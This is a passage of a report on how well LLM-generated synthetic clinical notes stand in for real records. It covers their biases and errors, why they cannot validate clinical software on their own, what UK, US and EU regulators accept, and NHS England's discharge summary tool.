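| Some reasons for admission were vague, such as sepsis with no cause | Made the list of reasons more specific |
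| It was unclear what job the writer did | Added clearer roles and sign-offs |

GPT-4o also gave almost every patient an allergy to penicillin. The team fixed this by having a program choose the allergies instead of the model. The program picks them at random, according to how common each one is nationally, and puts the result in the prompt.

This kind of fix works only if someone has noticed the fault and knows the correct rate. An allergy that appears in nearly every record is hard to miss. But if GPT-4o gave 10% of patients a history of depression when the true rate was 5%, the 70-patient dataset would contain seven cases instead of three or four, and nobody reading the notes would find that odd. Picking allergies separately also doesn't reproduce any link between an allergy and the rest of the patient's history.

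The clinicians' comments improved the pipeline, but they had not reviewed the "Silver" set of notes that NHS England released. The clinician-reviewed "Gold" set was not yet available when the paper appeared.

### Local habits and unstated knowledge

Hospital staff write notes for their colleagues. A note might say "usual plan as per Dr Ahmed", which is useful only to people, such as the ward's nurses, who know what Dr Ahmed usually does. Poulett and colleagues accept that their pipeline can't capture the unstated knowledge and local practices behind real notes.

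Generated notes often explain too much. For *Almost Clinical* (2026), Sharoff, Baker and colleagues used two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, to write British mental health records for 12,960 invented patients. A professor of mental health nursing read a sample and found that some referral letters explained a common type of antidepressant to other mental health teams. Some letters supposedly meant for patients or other health services were addressed to courts.

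The models also tended to follow American practice, for example by recommending psychotherapy first where the NHS would usually start with cognitive behavioural therapy. Llama's output sometimes confused Sections 2 and 3 of the Mental Health Act, which allow hospitals to detain people for different purposes. Sharoff and colleagues think the models were imitating textbooks, research papers and court reports, because their training data probably didn't include real patient records.

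A model given real notes as examples can pick up local habits, but possibly only one person's. Cox, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models*, put anonymised notes from cleft lip and palate operations in GPT-4o's prompts. A senior surgeon who read 30 of the generated notes found them acceptable, but they seemed to copy the style of the surgeon who had dictated the examples. Some passages were too wordy and others too thin, and steps of the operation were sometimes slightly out of order. The reviewer knew the notes were synthetic and used no fixed scoring scheme.

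### Short entries and missing answers

The shortest note in SynGP500 has 213 words, whereas real GPs sometimes write a single line. Songsiritat wanted every note to be useful, and acknowledges that the dataset may have too few very sparse entries. But software for general practice has to handle one-line notes, even if only by detecting that they don't contain the answer.

Real notes may lack the information a developer wants to extract more often than the developer would expect. In *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction*, Gan, Barlow and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write epilepsy clinic letters for training software to extract how often patients have seizures. In 163 of their 300 real test letters (54%), the frequency was unknown because the letter either didn't mention seizures or gave no clear time frame. In a test set of 1,166 synthetic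 letters, the figure was 27%. The team had deliberately balanced the synthetic set, so GPT-5 didn't cause the difference. But a developer without real letters would have had little reason to expect that about half of them don't give a usable seizure frequency.

Common measures of quality can make this problem worse. When Lai and colleagues scored several sets of records for completeness, real ones from MIMIC-IV got 45 and one synthetic set got 97. A developer who tries to raise that score will make the notes less like real ones.

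### Contradictions, changed diagnoses and ward errors

When NHS England's pipeline generates a note about its example patient, Karl Birch, it gives GPT-4o a list of everything that has happened to him in hospital so far. A real doctor on a night shift may not have read that morning's notes or know that a scan result has come back. Two doctors can therefore write conflicting notes about the same patient on the same day, each reasonable given what the writer knew. Little in the pipeline would cause this kind of conflict between generated notes.

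Diagnoses also change. A patient admitted with pneumonia may turn out to have a blood clot in the lung, and a program that summarises the notes has to work out which diagnosis still stands. Poulett and colleagues considered an option for more complex patient journeys, with a wrong initial diagnosis or an infection caught in hospital, but didn't have time to build it. They also didn't get round to shortening the ward-round notes from later in a patient's stay or cutting the nursing and therapy entries to a realistic number.

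The pipeline adds random typing errors, but real notes also contain more serious errors that come from the way people work. For example, a doctor in a hurry might copy yesterday's note and forget to delete "catheter in place" after a nurse has removed the catheter. The copied statement is now false and contradicts the nurse's note. Swapping letters at random can't create an error like this. A developer could add such errors deliberately, but would need real notes to find out which kinds are common.

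### An early test with GPT-3.5

Falis, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?*, wanted more examples of rare diagnoses to train software that assigns diagnosis codes. They chose 114 codes that each appeared fewer than 100 times in 110,442 real discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, including 16 that didn't appear at all.

For most of these codes, the team copied the complete code lists of real patients who had the code to bring the total up to 100. It randomly dropped up to five other codes from the copies to add variety. For the 16 missing codes, it took the list of a patient with a closely related code and swapped in the missing one.

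GPT-3.5 received the official description of every code on a list and was told to write a discharge summary of up to 4,000 words that included a social and family history. It was also told to give exact numbers instead of ranges and to avoid the word "unspecified", which is common in the official descriptions. It wrote 9,606 summaries.

The team trained three coding programs with and without these summaries, then tested them on 7,851 real ones. Adding the synthetic summaries lowered micro-F1 across all codes by between 0.1 and 1 point out of 100. On the 114 rarer codes, it raised macro-F1 from 6.6 to 11.9 for one program, from 13.9 to 17.7 for another, and from 14.5 to 15.0 for the third. The summaries therefore helped with rare diagnoses while barely reducing overall performance, although scores on the rarer codes stayed low. They did almost nothing for the codes with no real examples, where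 one program got a single code right and the other two got none.

Four clinicians then read ten of the synthetic summaries and the ten real ones whose code lists GPT-3.5 had used. They were co-authors of the study but had not helped develop the method. Nobody told them which summaries were synthetic, though they said it was possible to tell. These are their average scores out of 5:

| What they judged | Real | Synthetic |
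|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the rare conditions | 4.35 | 4.53 |
| Supporting information about the rare conditions | 4.68 | 3.00 |
| Whether such a patient could exist | 4.75 | 3.15 |
| Whether the hospital stay was plausible | 4.78 | 2.25 |
| Suitability for clinical use | 4.55 | 2.23 |

The clinicians often disagreed about individual summaries, but the gap between real and synthetic summaries was large on most questions. They found that GPT-3.5 stated the conditions correctly but did not connect them. It described the complications of one patient's diabetes as if they were unrelated, and gave earwax the same prominence as critical illnesses. It mentioned "a traumatic event" without explaining what happened. It also wrote "anaemia, which was unspecified", despite the instruction to avoid the word "unspecified".

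Some of these faults probably came from the method. A list of codes doesn't show which problem came first or which one mattered most, so GPT-3.5 had to invent both. NHS England's pipeline partly avoids this by setting out the events in order before it generates any notes.

Falis and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 assign codes. Its F1 was 48.2 on summaries it had generated but only 14.8 on real ones. The first score is inflated because the model was given the official code descriptions when it coded its own summaries. Still, doctors seldom use the official wording, which probably explains part of the difference.

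### Have newer models closed the gap?

Under some conditions, newer models can write records that doctors mistake for real ones. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, used the open model Kimi 2.5 to turn questions in the style of American medical exams into records for 1,268 fictional patients. Ten physicians each reviewed five synthetic and five real records without knowing which were which. They were right 53% of the time, about the same as guessing.

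However, Park and colleagues had first converted the real records, from MIMIC-IV, into the same format as the synthetic ones. They spelled out laboratory abbreviations, cut radiology reports down to their conclusions and removed sections that only one kind of record could have. This was sensible because the layout would otherwise have shown which records were real, but it also removed many of the differences that software has to handle in a hospital. They left the doctors' sentences unchanged, so the result is reasonable evidence that the clinical content was believable. They acknowledge that they didn't deliberately add gaps, contradictions or documentation errors to the synthetic records.

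Gan and colleagues edited real letters from a London hospital into ten templates, which GPT-5 used to write synthetic epilepsy letters. Software trained only on the synthetic letters did fairly well on real ones, with a micro-F1 of up to 0.86 when sorting patients into four broad groups. The synthetic letters evidently describe seizures much as real ones do, but this test didn't measure how realistic the rest of the text was.

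Spoken language may be harder to imitate. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), clinicians judged conversations as well as notes, and correctly identified 86% of synthetic cases and 64% of real ones. The synthetic conversations were recognizable by their perfect turn-taking and polished sentences, whereas real speakers interrupted each other and changed the subject.

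Software can also detect differences that people miss. In *The detectability paradox*, medical experts could tell machine-written reports from human ones only about 60% of the time, while a program was right about 98% of the time. The two kinds of text must therefore differ in consistent ways.

These studies used different documents and different judges, so they can't show how much of the improvement since GPT-3.5 is due to better models. Single records written by newer models seem much closer to real ones in how believable they are. There is much less evidence that these models reproduce the omissions, conflicts and local writing habits found across a whole hospital's notes.

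### Stereotyped and missing patients

Sharoff and colleagues designed matching sets of patients who differed only in details such as ethnicity, which makes bias easy to see. Marijuana appeared 25 times in Llama's records of White British patients and 1,189 times in its records of Afro-Caribbean patients. There were twice as many Afro-Caribbean patients, because the team described them in two ways, so the rate per patient was about 24 times as high. The rate for cocaine was three to four times as high. In Mistral's records, marijuana appeared only about one and a half times as often per Afro-Caribbean patient as per White British patient.

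A word count doesn't distinguish a patient who uses marijuana from one who denies using it. But nothing in the patients' details justified mentioning marijuana more often for Afro-Caribbean patients, and software trained on Llama's notes could learn to associate this group with drugs.

Larger models have similar problems. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites a study in which GPT-4's invented patient cases consistently relied on stereotypes about which groups get which diseases. It also cites a review in which 22 of 24 studies found demographic bias in medical language models.

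Rewording real notes seems safer in this respect. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* compared software trained on real notes with software trained on reworded ones and found no significant difference in how fairly the two predicted deaths and readmissions across age, sex and ethnic groups. A model that rewords a note already has the patient's history, so it has less room to rely on stereotypes.

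Some generated datasets leave out whole groups of patients. SynGP500 includes no children. Sharoff and colleagues' patients are all either 25 or 50 years old, and none are South Asian. NHS England creates patient names by combining the most common British first names and surnames, which probably leaves out many names from smaller ethnic groups. A de-identification program that learned names only from these notes might be more likely to miss those names in real records.

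### How invented details become wrong labels

Suppose a developer is training software to recognise chest pain, and the plan for one synthetic patient specifies pneumonia without chest pain. The model writes a convincing note but adds that it "hurts to breathe in", because this is common in pneumonia. The label still records no chest pain, so the software learns that "hurts to breathe in" doesn't mean chest pain. A reader would notice the mistake only by comparing the note with its label.

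Sometimes a generated note matches its label but describes the wrong treatment. Sharoff and colleagues' models tended to give doses at or above the top of the recommended range, and sometimes suggested valproate for women of child-bearing age, who should generally not be given it because of the harm it can cause. Software trained on these notes to suggest treatments would learn such prescriptions as correct.

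Models introduce errors even when they reword a real note. *Systematic Evaluation* used Gemini 2.5 to check a small sample of reworded notes, containing more than 10,000 separate facts, against the originals. When Llama 3.1 reworded long notes whole, it kept only about 31% of the facts. When it reworded them in smaller chunks, it kept 79%, but the share of its statements that the original supported fell from 90% to 87%. The model no longer had access to the rest of the note and filled some gaps with guesses. Most errors came from misreading the clinical context, but others were simpler, such as mistaking a blood pressure for a breathing rate.

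A second check by a language model can remove some bad labels. Gan and colleagues had GPT-5 read each finished letter and work out the seizure frequency, then discarded any letter where the answer didn't match the intended label. But this also tends to remove difficult letters. In a trial with 1,924 examples, 190 still failed after two rounds of checking, and complex examples failed most often. Giving GPT-5 worked explanations for the hard cases reduced the failures to 150. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* also warns that a checking model with the same blind spots as the generator may approve its mistakes.

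### Asking for rare cases

Generated notes have one clear advantage over a single clinic's records, as Songsiritat argues for SynGP500, because a developer can request as many cases of a rare disease as needed. A generator can write notes for 50 patients with Addison's disease in an afternoon.

There is some evidence that synthetic text helps when real examples are scarce. GPT-3.5's summaries improved coding of the rarer diagnoses. *Systematic Evaluation* found a larger relative gain after adding reworded notes to real ones, with micro-F1 rising from 0.04 to 0.10 on 391 codes that each appeared only ten times. Cox and colleagues found smaller benefits. When a program had only three or four real cleft lip operations to learn from, adding synthetic notes raised its AUC from 0.915 to 0.929, well within the variation between repeated runs. With twice as many real cases, the synthetic notes made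 no clear difference.

All three studies had some real examples of most of the conditions. GPT-3.5's summaries hardly helped with the 16 missing codes, which had no real examples. Songsiritat hasn't yet tested whether SynGP500 improves performance on uncommon conditions.

Models also seem less reliable on rare diseases, for which extra cases would be most useful. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of generated teaching cases, reports that experts often judged the cases accurate, particularly for common conditions, but that errors and contradictions were also frequent. Poulett and colleagues can request notes about rare diseases, but they warn that their notes may still describe average cases.

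Fifty generated patients with Addison's disease may all have the textbook symptoms of tiredness, weight loss and darkened skin. A real patient might first see three different GPs, who put the tiredness down to work, low mood and a virus respectively. Software meant to catch the disease early needs to be trained on notes like those three. A developer can ask a model to generate such notes only after learning from real records or experienced doctors how the diagnosis gets missed.

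## Why can synthetic notes not validate a clinical system on their own?

Songsiritat describes SynGP500 as a stepping stone that "cannot replace real-world clinical data for production system development or comprehensive validation". Building software for actual patient care requires notes from the place where it will run, and validating it means showing that it works well enough on the patients and documents there. Synthetic notes contain only what their author expects those patients and documents to be like, and the author may be wrong.

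### Building for a particular hospital

A team building a tool that reads notes and lists each patient's diagnoses can use synthetic notes for a first version, but the version used in a hospital must handle whatever the hospital's record system sends it. That system might cut notes off at 4,000 characters, paste in test results as columns without headings, or send the same letter three times. Developers usually discover these problems by looking at the system's real output.

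Errors are local too. For example, dictation software in one clinic may turn "no chest pain" into "known chest pain".

The mix of cases also matters, even if the tool reads every kind of note equally well. Suppose a program catches 95% of cases of giant cell arteritis and wrongly flags 2% of other notes. (These numbers are invented.) In a synthetic set where 1% of notes describe the disease, about one flag in three is correct:

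0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.32

In a clinic where only one note in 5,000 describes the condition, fewer than one alert in 100 is correct, and doctors will probably start ignoring the alerts. SynGP500 deliberately includes more uncommon conditions than a GP would normally see, which may help with training but makes it a poor guide to how often an alert would be correct in a real clinic.

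### What validation has to show

People use the word "validation" for different things. Songsiritat uses it for checks on the dataset, such as the comparison with BEACH. AI developers often use it for adjusting a model during training. Medical-device regulators use it for evidence about the finished product. Even if a dataset passes all its checks, software trained on it may not be fit for use.

The FDA, the US medical device regulator, defined validation in draft guidance from January 2025 as objective evidence that the "particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". That wording comes from US regulations that switched to an international standard in February 2026, but the FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar.

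It is hard to show with synthetic notes alone that a system works for its "specific intended use". A company that sells a tool for finding diagnoses in Australian GPs' notes has to show that the tool finds them in notes those GPs wrote. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said in April 2026 that developers should validate AI in the population it is intended for, according to MedTech Dive.

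Real notes don't automatically meet this standard. Discharge summaries from Boston would reveal little about a clinic in Alice Springs, and a clinic's own notes from 2019 may predate its current record system. The FDA's draft calls such changes in a tool's input "data drift". According to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, the agency says companies have evaluated many AI devices with tests on past data and fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing real conditions.

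Unlike synthetic notes, a random sample of a clinic's recent notes includes problems that nobody thought of, roughly as often as they occur.

The American regulations required testing under "actual or simulated use conditions", so a test on synthetic notes could form part of a validation. But somebody has to show that the simulation is close enough to real conditions, which means comparing the synthetic notes with real ones.

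### Why a bigger synthetic test doesn't help

The numbers in this example are invented. A tool finds the right diagnosis in 98% of notes of the kinds that appear in a synthetic test set. The hospital's real notes also include kinds that the set lacks, such as one-line entries and notes that contradict each other. On those, the tool finds the diagnosis only 80% of the time. If they make up 20% of the hospital's notes, the true rate is

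0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 80% = 94.4%

The synthetic test suggests that the tool will miss 200 diagnoses in 10,000 notes, when it will actually miss 560.

Developers usually report a margin of error with a score like this. For a rate *p* measured on *n* notes, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The table compares the results a developer could expect from three tests:

| Test set | Expected score | Margin of error | Range |
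|---|---|---|---|
| 500 synthetic notes | 98% | ±1.2 points | 96.8% to 99.2% |
| 50,000 synthetic notes | 98% | ±0.12 points | 97.9% to 98.1% |
| 500 real notes, chosen at random | 94.4% | ±2.0 points | 92.4% to 96.4% |

Using 100 times as many synthetic notes makes the margin of error ten times smaller, but the score is still wrong. The margin reflects only random variation in which notes the generator produced, not differences between those notes and the hospital's. Someone who saw only the scores and margins would probably trust the test on 50,000 synthetic notes most, although the test on 500 real notes gives a far more accurate score.

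A synthetic test overstates performance by the share of real notes whose kinds are missing from the synthetic set, multiplied by the drop in performance on those notes. Here, that is 0.2 × 18, or 3.6 points. Neither number can be worked out from the synthetic notes. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* also warns that a synthetic test can't detect this kind of shortfall on real text.

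The mistake could also go the other way. A generator that wrote unusually convoluted notes would make the tool look worse than it is.

Even an accurate average can hide a serious failure. If the tool failed on every note from consultations with an interpreter, and these were 1% of all notes, its overall score would fall by only about one point, but patients would be affected every time they used an interpreter.

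### When related models write, answer and grade

A synthetic test is even weaker if related language models write the notes, do the task and grade the answers. Suppose a model takes "?PE" to mean a confirmed pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), when doctors use it for a suspected one. The model writes "?PE" in a note about a patient with a confirmed clot. A tool built on the same model reads the note and records a clot, and the same model grades the answer as correct. The tool gets full marks, but in a real hospital it would record clots in patients who turned out not to have them.

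A grader that shares a tool's faults can considerably inflate the tool's score. Suppose a tool is wrong on ten notes out of 100. If a grader misses one of those errors, the measured accuracy will be 91%. A related grader that makes many of the same mistakes as the tool might miss seven, giving a measured accuracy of 97%.

Some published results may partly reflect this problem. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.98 when sorting messages it had written, and GPT-3.5 coded its own discharge summaries far better than real ones. Neither experiment separated the effect of shared faults from the effect of the generated text being easier. *Clinical Communication Processing* argues, without measuring the effect, that a model tested only on synthetic text has faced "a world its own family generated".

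Using unrelated models to write and grade the text should help. In one of the survey's projects, Google's Gemma wrote messages from cancer patients, and two models from other companies judged their quality. But language models are trained on much of the same public text, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. Having clinicians grade a random sample of the answers is a better check on the grading, but it doesn't fix a test set whose notes are unlike the hospital's.

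A published test set can also end up in a model's training data. Anyone can download SynGP500, including companies that collect text to train language models. If a future model has been trained on the 500 notes, a high score on them might reflect memorization.

### Synthetic trust

In *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, a Viewpoint article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) define synthetic trust as unwarranted confidence in AI models trained on synthetic data. It comes from assuming that the data preserves the clinical validity and diversity of real populations. They discuss tables of patient data and exclude text from language models because they think its risks and remedies are substantially different, but their statistical argument also applies to notes.

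One of their examples is a set of 1,000 synthetic patients generated from the records of only ten Native American people. Analysing it as if it described 1,000 people would give margins of error ten times too narrow, because the extra rows add no information about other Native Americans. If five of the ten had diabetes, the real data would support an estimate of roughly 50%, plus or minus 31 percentage points, but the synthetic set would appear to support 50%, plus or minus 3.

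Koul and colleagues also blame common biases. People overrate advanced technology, defer to automated results and readily accept data that matches their expectations. The last bias seems a particular danger with notes generated from scratch, because a doctor who designs fictional patients and then reviews them is likely to find them believable.

The article proposes three measures for judging whether trust is justified, with example limits:

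- no more than 10% divergence from the distribution of real data
- no more than a 5% drop in sensitivity for under-represented groups
- no more than a 1% risk of re-identification

It doesn't explain how the limits were chosen. A developer also needs real data to check at least the first two. A synthetic set missing a fifth of a hospital's note types might well fail the first, but no one could tell without the hospital's notes to compare it with.

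Koul and colleagues also want developers to disclose how they made the data and how much of it is synthetic. They want clinicians to search the data for implausible records, and developers to monitor after deployment whether accuracy on real patients falls below the baseline measured on synthetic data. These precautions are sensible, but the article reports no experiment showing how well they work.

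In one passage, Koul and colleagues go further and suggest labelling synthetic data as flawed and restricting it to exploratory analysis. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with their own safeguards for deploying models trained partly on synthetic data. Applying it to notes could also discourage useful safety tests.

### What regulators accept

#### The United Kingdom

*Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) sets out the views of an expert group convened by the PHG Foundation and the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices. It is not official MHRA guidance. It deals mainly with tabular data and excludes free text, although the group thought some of its principles might inform later guidance on text.

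The group's main conclusion is that synthetic data should supplement established evidence, not replace it. In most cases, a manufacturer shouldn't rely on synthetic data alone without a very strong justification, and it should generally rely on synthetic data less for riskier devices. The group calls testing on unseen real-world data the "gold standard" before a device goes on sale, but says regulators may accept a synthetic test set if the manufacturer can justify it.

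Acceptable reasons for using synthetic data include enlarging a small real dataset, filling gaps for under-represented patients, comparing models under the same conditions, and testing rare or extreme cases. The group presents its expectations as questions for manufacturers, which amount to asking for:

- an account of the source data, the method of generation and its assumptions
- evidence that the synthetic data resembles real data and represents the intended patients
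- checks by human experts and against any available real data, if the manufacturer has used synthetic data to enlarge a real dataset
- proper separation between training and test data, and an explanation of how the generator differs from the model it supports
- monitoring after the device goes on sale, with extra measures if doubts remain because of the synthetic data

The group recommends that developers put fidelity to the real data ahead of privacy measures such as differential privacy, and protect patients by restricting access instead. This conflicts with the usual reason for making synthetic data. Synthetic data that satisfies a regulator may therefore be too close to real records for open release. SynGP500, by contrast, is easy to share but has not been tested against real GP notes.

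#### The United States

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The paper isn't guidance and proposes no change in policy. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, describes two stages of testing before a device goes on sale.

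The first is benchmarking, which is large-scale testing of the finished device outside the clinic. Testers might check whether it recognises emergencies, calculates doses correctly and gives the same answer when a question is reworded. Synthetic notes could supply much of the test material.

The second stage is clinical confirmation, because benchmarks may not fully predict how a device will perform in use. Hall Render's *FDA seeks input on the future of GenAI enabled medical device oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists five possible methods:

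- running the device on past inputs from real patients
- running it alongside normal care without using its output (shadow deployment)
- having it interact with actors who play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its work on real cases
- carrying out a prospective clinical study

The choice would depend on the device and its risks, and not every device would need a prospective study. According to Innolitics, synthetic data could supplement the past inputs where real data is scarce. The FDA is evidently open to some simulation even at this stage, since actors aren't real patients either.

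The discussion paper also says that, to avoid circular grading, the experts who judge the device's answers should be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. This would still apply if the "expert" were a language model, so a company that used GPT to grade a GPT-based device would have trouble meeting that expectation.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which has a commercial interest in cheaper approval, has campaigned for this and proposed generating synthetic test data for each site and running the device on it every night. If the test notes stayed the same, a sudden change in scores would be a good sign that a supplier had altered the model. The test would not reveal a change in the hospital's own notes unless someone kept updating the synthetic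 ones to match.

These questions are still open. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, which offered competing advice. The agency also has not finalized its January 2025 draft. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, for guidance the agency will publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

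#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the data used to train and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for their intended purpose. This wording doesn't exclude synthetic test notes, but a developer would need evidence about real patients and records to show that the notes were representative. Yalic's European white paper from September 2025, *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, lists legal governance and benchmarking standards among the remaining uncertainties.

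#### Software that isn't a medical device

Some software that handles notes may fall outside medical-device rules. The FDA regulates medical devices rather than generative AI as such, and Innolitics suggests that a tool for writing up consultations may not count as a device. A hospital that buys such a tool can't assume a regulator has examined the evidence for it. If the supplier has tested it only on synthetic notes, the hospital should test it on its own notes before relying on it.

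### Why failures are more informative than passes

A synthetic test can show that a tool is unsafe, but it can't establish on its own that the tool is safe. *Clinical Communication Processing* includes a project in which GPT-4 wrote the complaints of patients arriving at an emergency department, and several models sorted them into urgent and non-urgent. One model, DistilBERT, was right 96% of the time, but its recall was 0.594, so it missed about four in ten urgent cases. A simpler program was right only 81% of the time but had a recall of 0.873.

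Nobody knows how many real emergencies DistilBERT would miss, but a hospital wouldn't need the exact figure to decide that the model isn't ready to sort patients by itself.

Synthetic tests also allow developers to compare models on the same cases while changing one thing at a time. In another of the survey's projects, a language model rewrote 1,200 short descriptions of symptoms, adding repetition, digressions and personal stories but keeping the diagnosis the same. Four models then had to choose the right disease from 24. These are their accuracy scores:

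| Model | Clean text | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.3% | 79.2% |
| ClinicalBERT | 97.9% | 86.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 97.1% | 87.1% |
| Naïve Bayes | 93.8% | 77.5% |

BERT was narrowly the best on clean text but fell well behind two of the others on rambling descriptions. A developer who had tested only clean text might have chosen it. The ranking could still be different for real patients, who may not ramble the way a language model does.

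Developers can also test for dangers that are too rare to wait for. For example, a tool that summarises notes might be required never to leave out a severe allergy. A team could generate 300 notes that mention one in awkward places, such as in the middle of a remark by the patient's daughter. Each omission would give the team a specific failure to investigate. Even if there were none, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, even on notes of exactly this kind.

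Passing tells a developer less because a synthetic test often leaves out the notes that would cause trouble. Suppose a safe tool has a 99% chance of passing a particular test and an unsafe one has an 80% chance. (These numbers are invented too.) If the developer starts out thinking that the tool is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a pass raises the probability that it is safe only from 50% to 55%:

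0.99 / (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 0.55

A failure raises the probability that it is unsafe from 50% to 95%:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95

Developers still need to check each failure, because the fault may lie in the synthetic note or its label. A clinician should read the note and decide whether a colleague could plausibly have written it and whether the expected answer is right. If so, the tool has a real weakness, even if the rest of the test set is unrepresentative. Checking the notes the tool got right can't rule out other weaknesses, because the test set may not include the notes it would get wrong.

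## Which tasks can synthetic notes take over from real records, and on what conditions?

Synthetic notes can replace real ones in tasks where nobody will draw conclusions about real patients from the result. In other tasks, they can supplement real notes, or a team can start with synthetic notes but has to finish with real ones.

| Task | Role of synthetic notes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Replace | A clinician has checked that the cases are correct and suit the lesson |
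| Software testing | Replace for routine checks | The files have the same format as the live system's, and the tester knows the right output |
| Demonstrations | Replace | The audience knows the patients are fictional, and nobody presents the demonstration as proof of accuracy |
| Method prototypes | Precede | A later test on real notes |
| Public benchmarks | Supplement | Clinicians have checked the answers, and models rank in the same order on real notes |
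| Adding rare cases to training data | Supplement | Better results on real rare cases than from repeating the real examples, with little loss on common ones |
| Final training | Supplement | A test on real notes, compared with a real-data baseline |
| Final validation | Precede | A test on a representative sample of recent notes from the place where the system will run |

Teaching is the task that most obviously benefits from quick access. In a webinar reported by Healthcare Innovation, Randi Foraker of Washington University said that students on a biomedical informatics course could download synthetic data immediately and finish a project in the eight weeks left of the semester. The data was messy and incomplete, which Foraker considered useful because students have to learn to handle such data. But it was derived from real records. Notes generated from scratch may be too tidy to teach that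 skill, though they would be adequate for teaching how to lay out a discharge summary.

In routine software tests, developers often run the same notes through a tool again after changing it. NHS England suggests using its synthetic notes this way to test changes to a tool's model or prompt. If a summary included the patient's penicillin allergy before the change but omits it afterwards, the developers know that the change caused a problem.

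A synthetic benchmark can expose a weakness that a simpler test would miss. In *AnchorSIPS*, Oliveira, Fong and colleagues (2026) released 10,000 fictional interviews with people who might be at risk of psychosis, a state in which someone loses touch with reality. Each decision about a patient is linked to the lines of the interview that support it. On 200 interviews, the best models had an F1 of 0.93 for recognising clear psychosis, but none scored above 0.29 for citing the right lines.

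Models lost marks for citing the interviewer's question along with the patient's answer. But a model that found every correct line and always added the question would still have scored 0.67, so this strict scoring can't explain the whole gap. Nobody yet knows whether the models would rank in the same order on real interviews.

Many developers now use commercial language models as they are. Instead of final training, they settle the prompts, and they need real notes for that too, because a prompt that works on tidy synthetic notes may fail on a ward's real ones.

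Some researchers rely on synthetic data more than the table suggests. Foraker's team has published results from synthetic tabular data without checking them against the original records, which it considered justified because earlier comparisons had given matching results, at least for some analyses. Researchers would need a similar series of comparisons for synthetic notes before they could make the same argument.

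### NHS England's discharge summary tool

NHS England and the London hospital trust Chelsea and Westminster developed a tool that uses a language model to draft part of a discharge summary from the patient's notes. A clinician edits the draft and remains responsible for it. Clinicians write some sections themselves, including the explanation of changes to medication and the advice on when to seek help.

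NHS England generated notes about fictional patients so that development and testing could begin while data governance delayed the use of real notes. It planned to keep using the synthetic notes alongside real data once it had access, but describes them as "not intended for comprehensive assurance".

Real data followed, but the paperwork took longer. In July 2025, NHS England's *FDP Data Governance Group* (2025) reviewed the tool's data protection impact assessment, which sets out how a project will use personal data and what could go wrong. Too few members attended to approve it, but those present asked for more detail on the type of AI, how people would review its output, and consultation with patients and GPs.

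Chelsea and Westminster began using the tool the following month, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). In January 2026, NHS England (2026) recorded that the assessment was still outstanding because the project was complex and staff were short of time over Christmas. In April, the assessment was "on track", but the team could not finalise it until the product reached its pilot stage. By the end of that month, the tool was live at two London trusts, as EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026) reported.

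The tool had therefore been in use for about eight months without a final assessment. An earlier version of the document may have covered this period, but the published minutes don't make that clear.

The evidence for the tool's safety comes from real patients. NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), the minutes of an advisory group that includes doctors' and patients' organisations, records the hospital team's April report. The team had audited summaries from each version of the tool after patients went home and had found no safety problems. It also reported that a clinical performance study had found significant improvements in quality over current practice, and that the tool saved 30–40% of the time, apparently in writing the summaries.

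These results are encouraging, but they came from the team that developed the tool, and the minutes don't include the number of summaries or the study's methods. Figures on patients' experience were not yet available. In March, the Royal College of GPs had called for an independent evaluation, with real-world tests in different settings, including high-pressure ones, and full publication of the findings.

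Synthetic data still has a role in training staff now that the tool is in use. The hospital showed the advisory group a practice version that runs on synthetic data, in which staff can choose a patient, check the notes and edit a draft.

NHS England also built a separate, simulated summarising tool for the AI Airlock, a programme run by the UK regulator, the MHRA, to try out ways of regulating medical AI. According to the NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, the team used no patient data to train or test the tool. NHS England's *Data Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026) describes its purpose as trying out procedures, such as how to monitor a tool's performance and when to go back to an earlier version. Synthetic notes suit this well because the developers can make performance fall on purpose and check whether the monitoring detects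 it.

It is hard to tell how much the synthetic notes sped up development of the real tool. NHS England has given no figure for the time they saved or the faults they revealed. Chelsea and Westminster was using the tool well before the notes became public in June 2026, though the developers may have had earlier versions of the notes.

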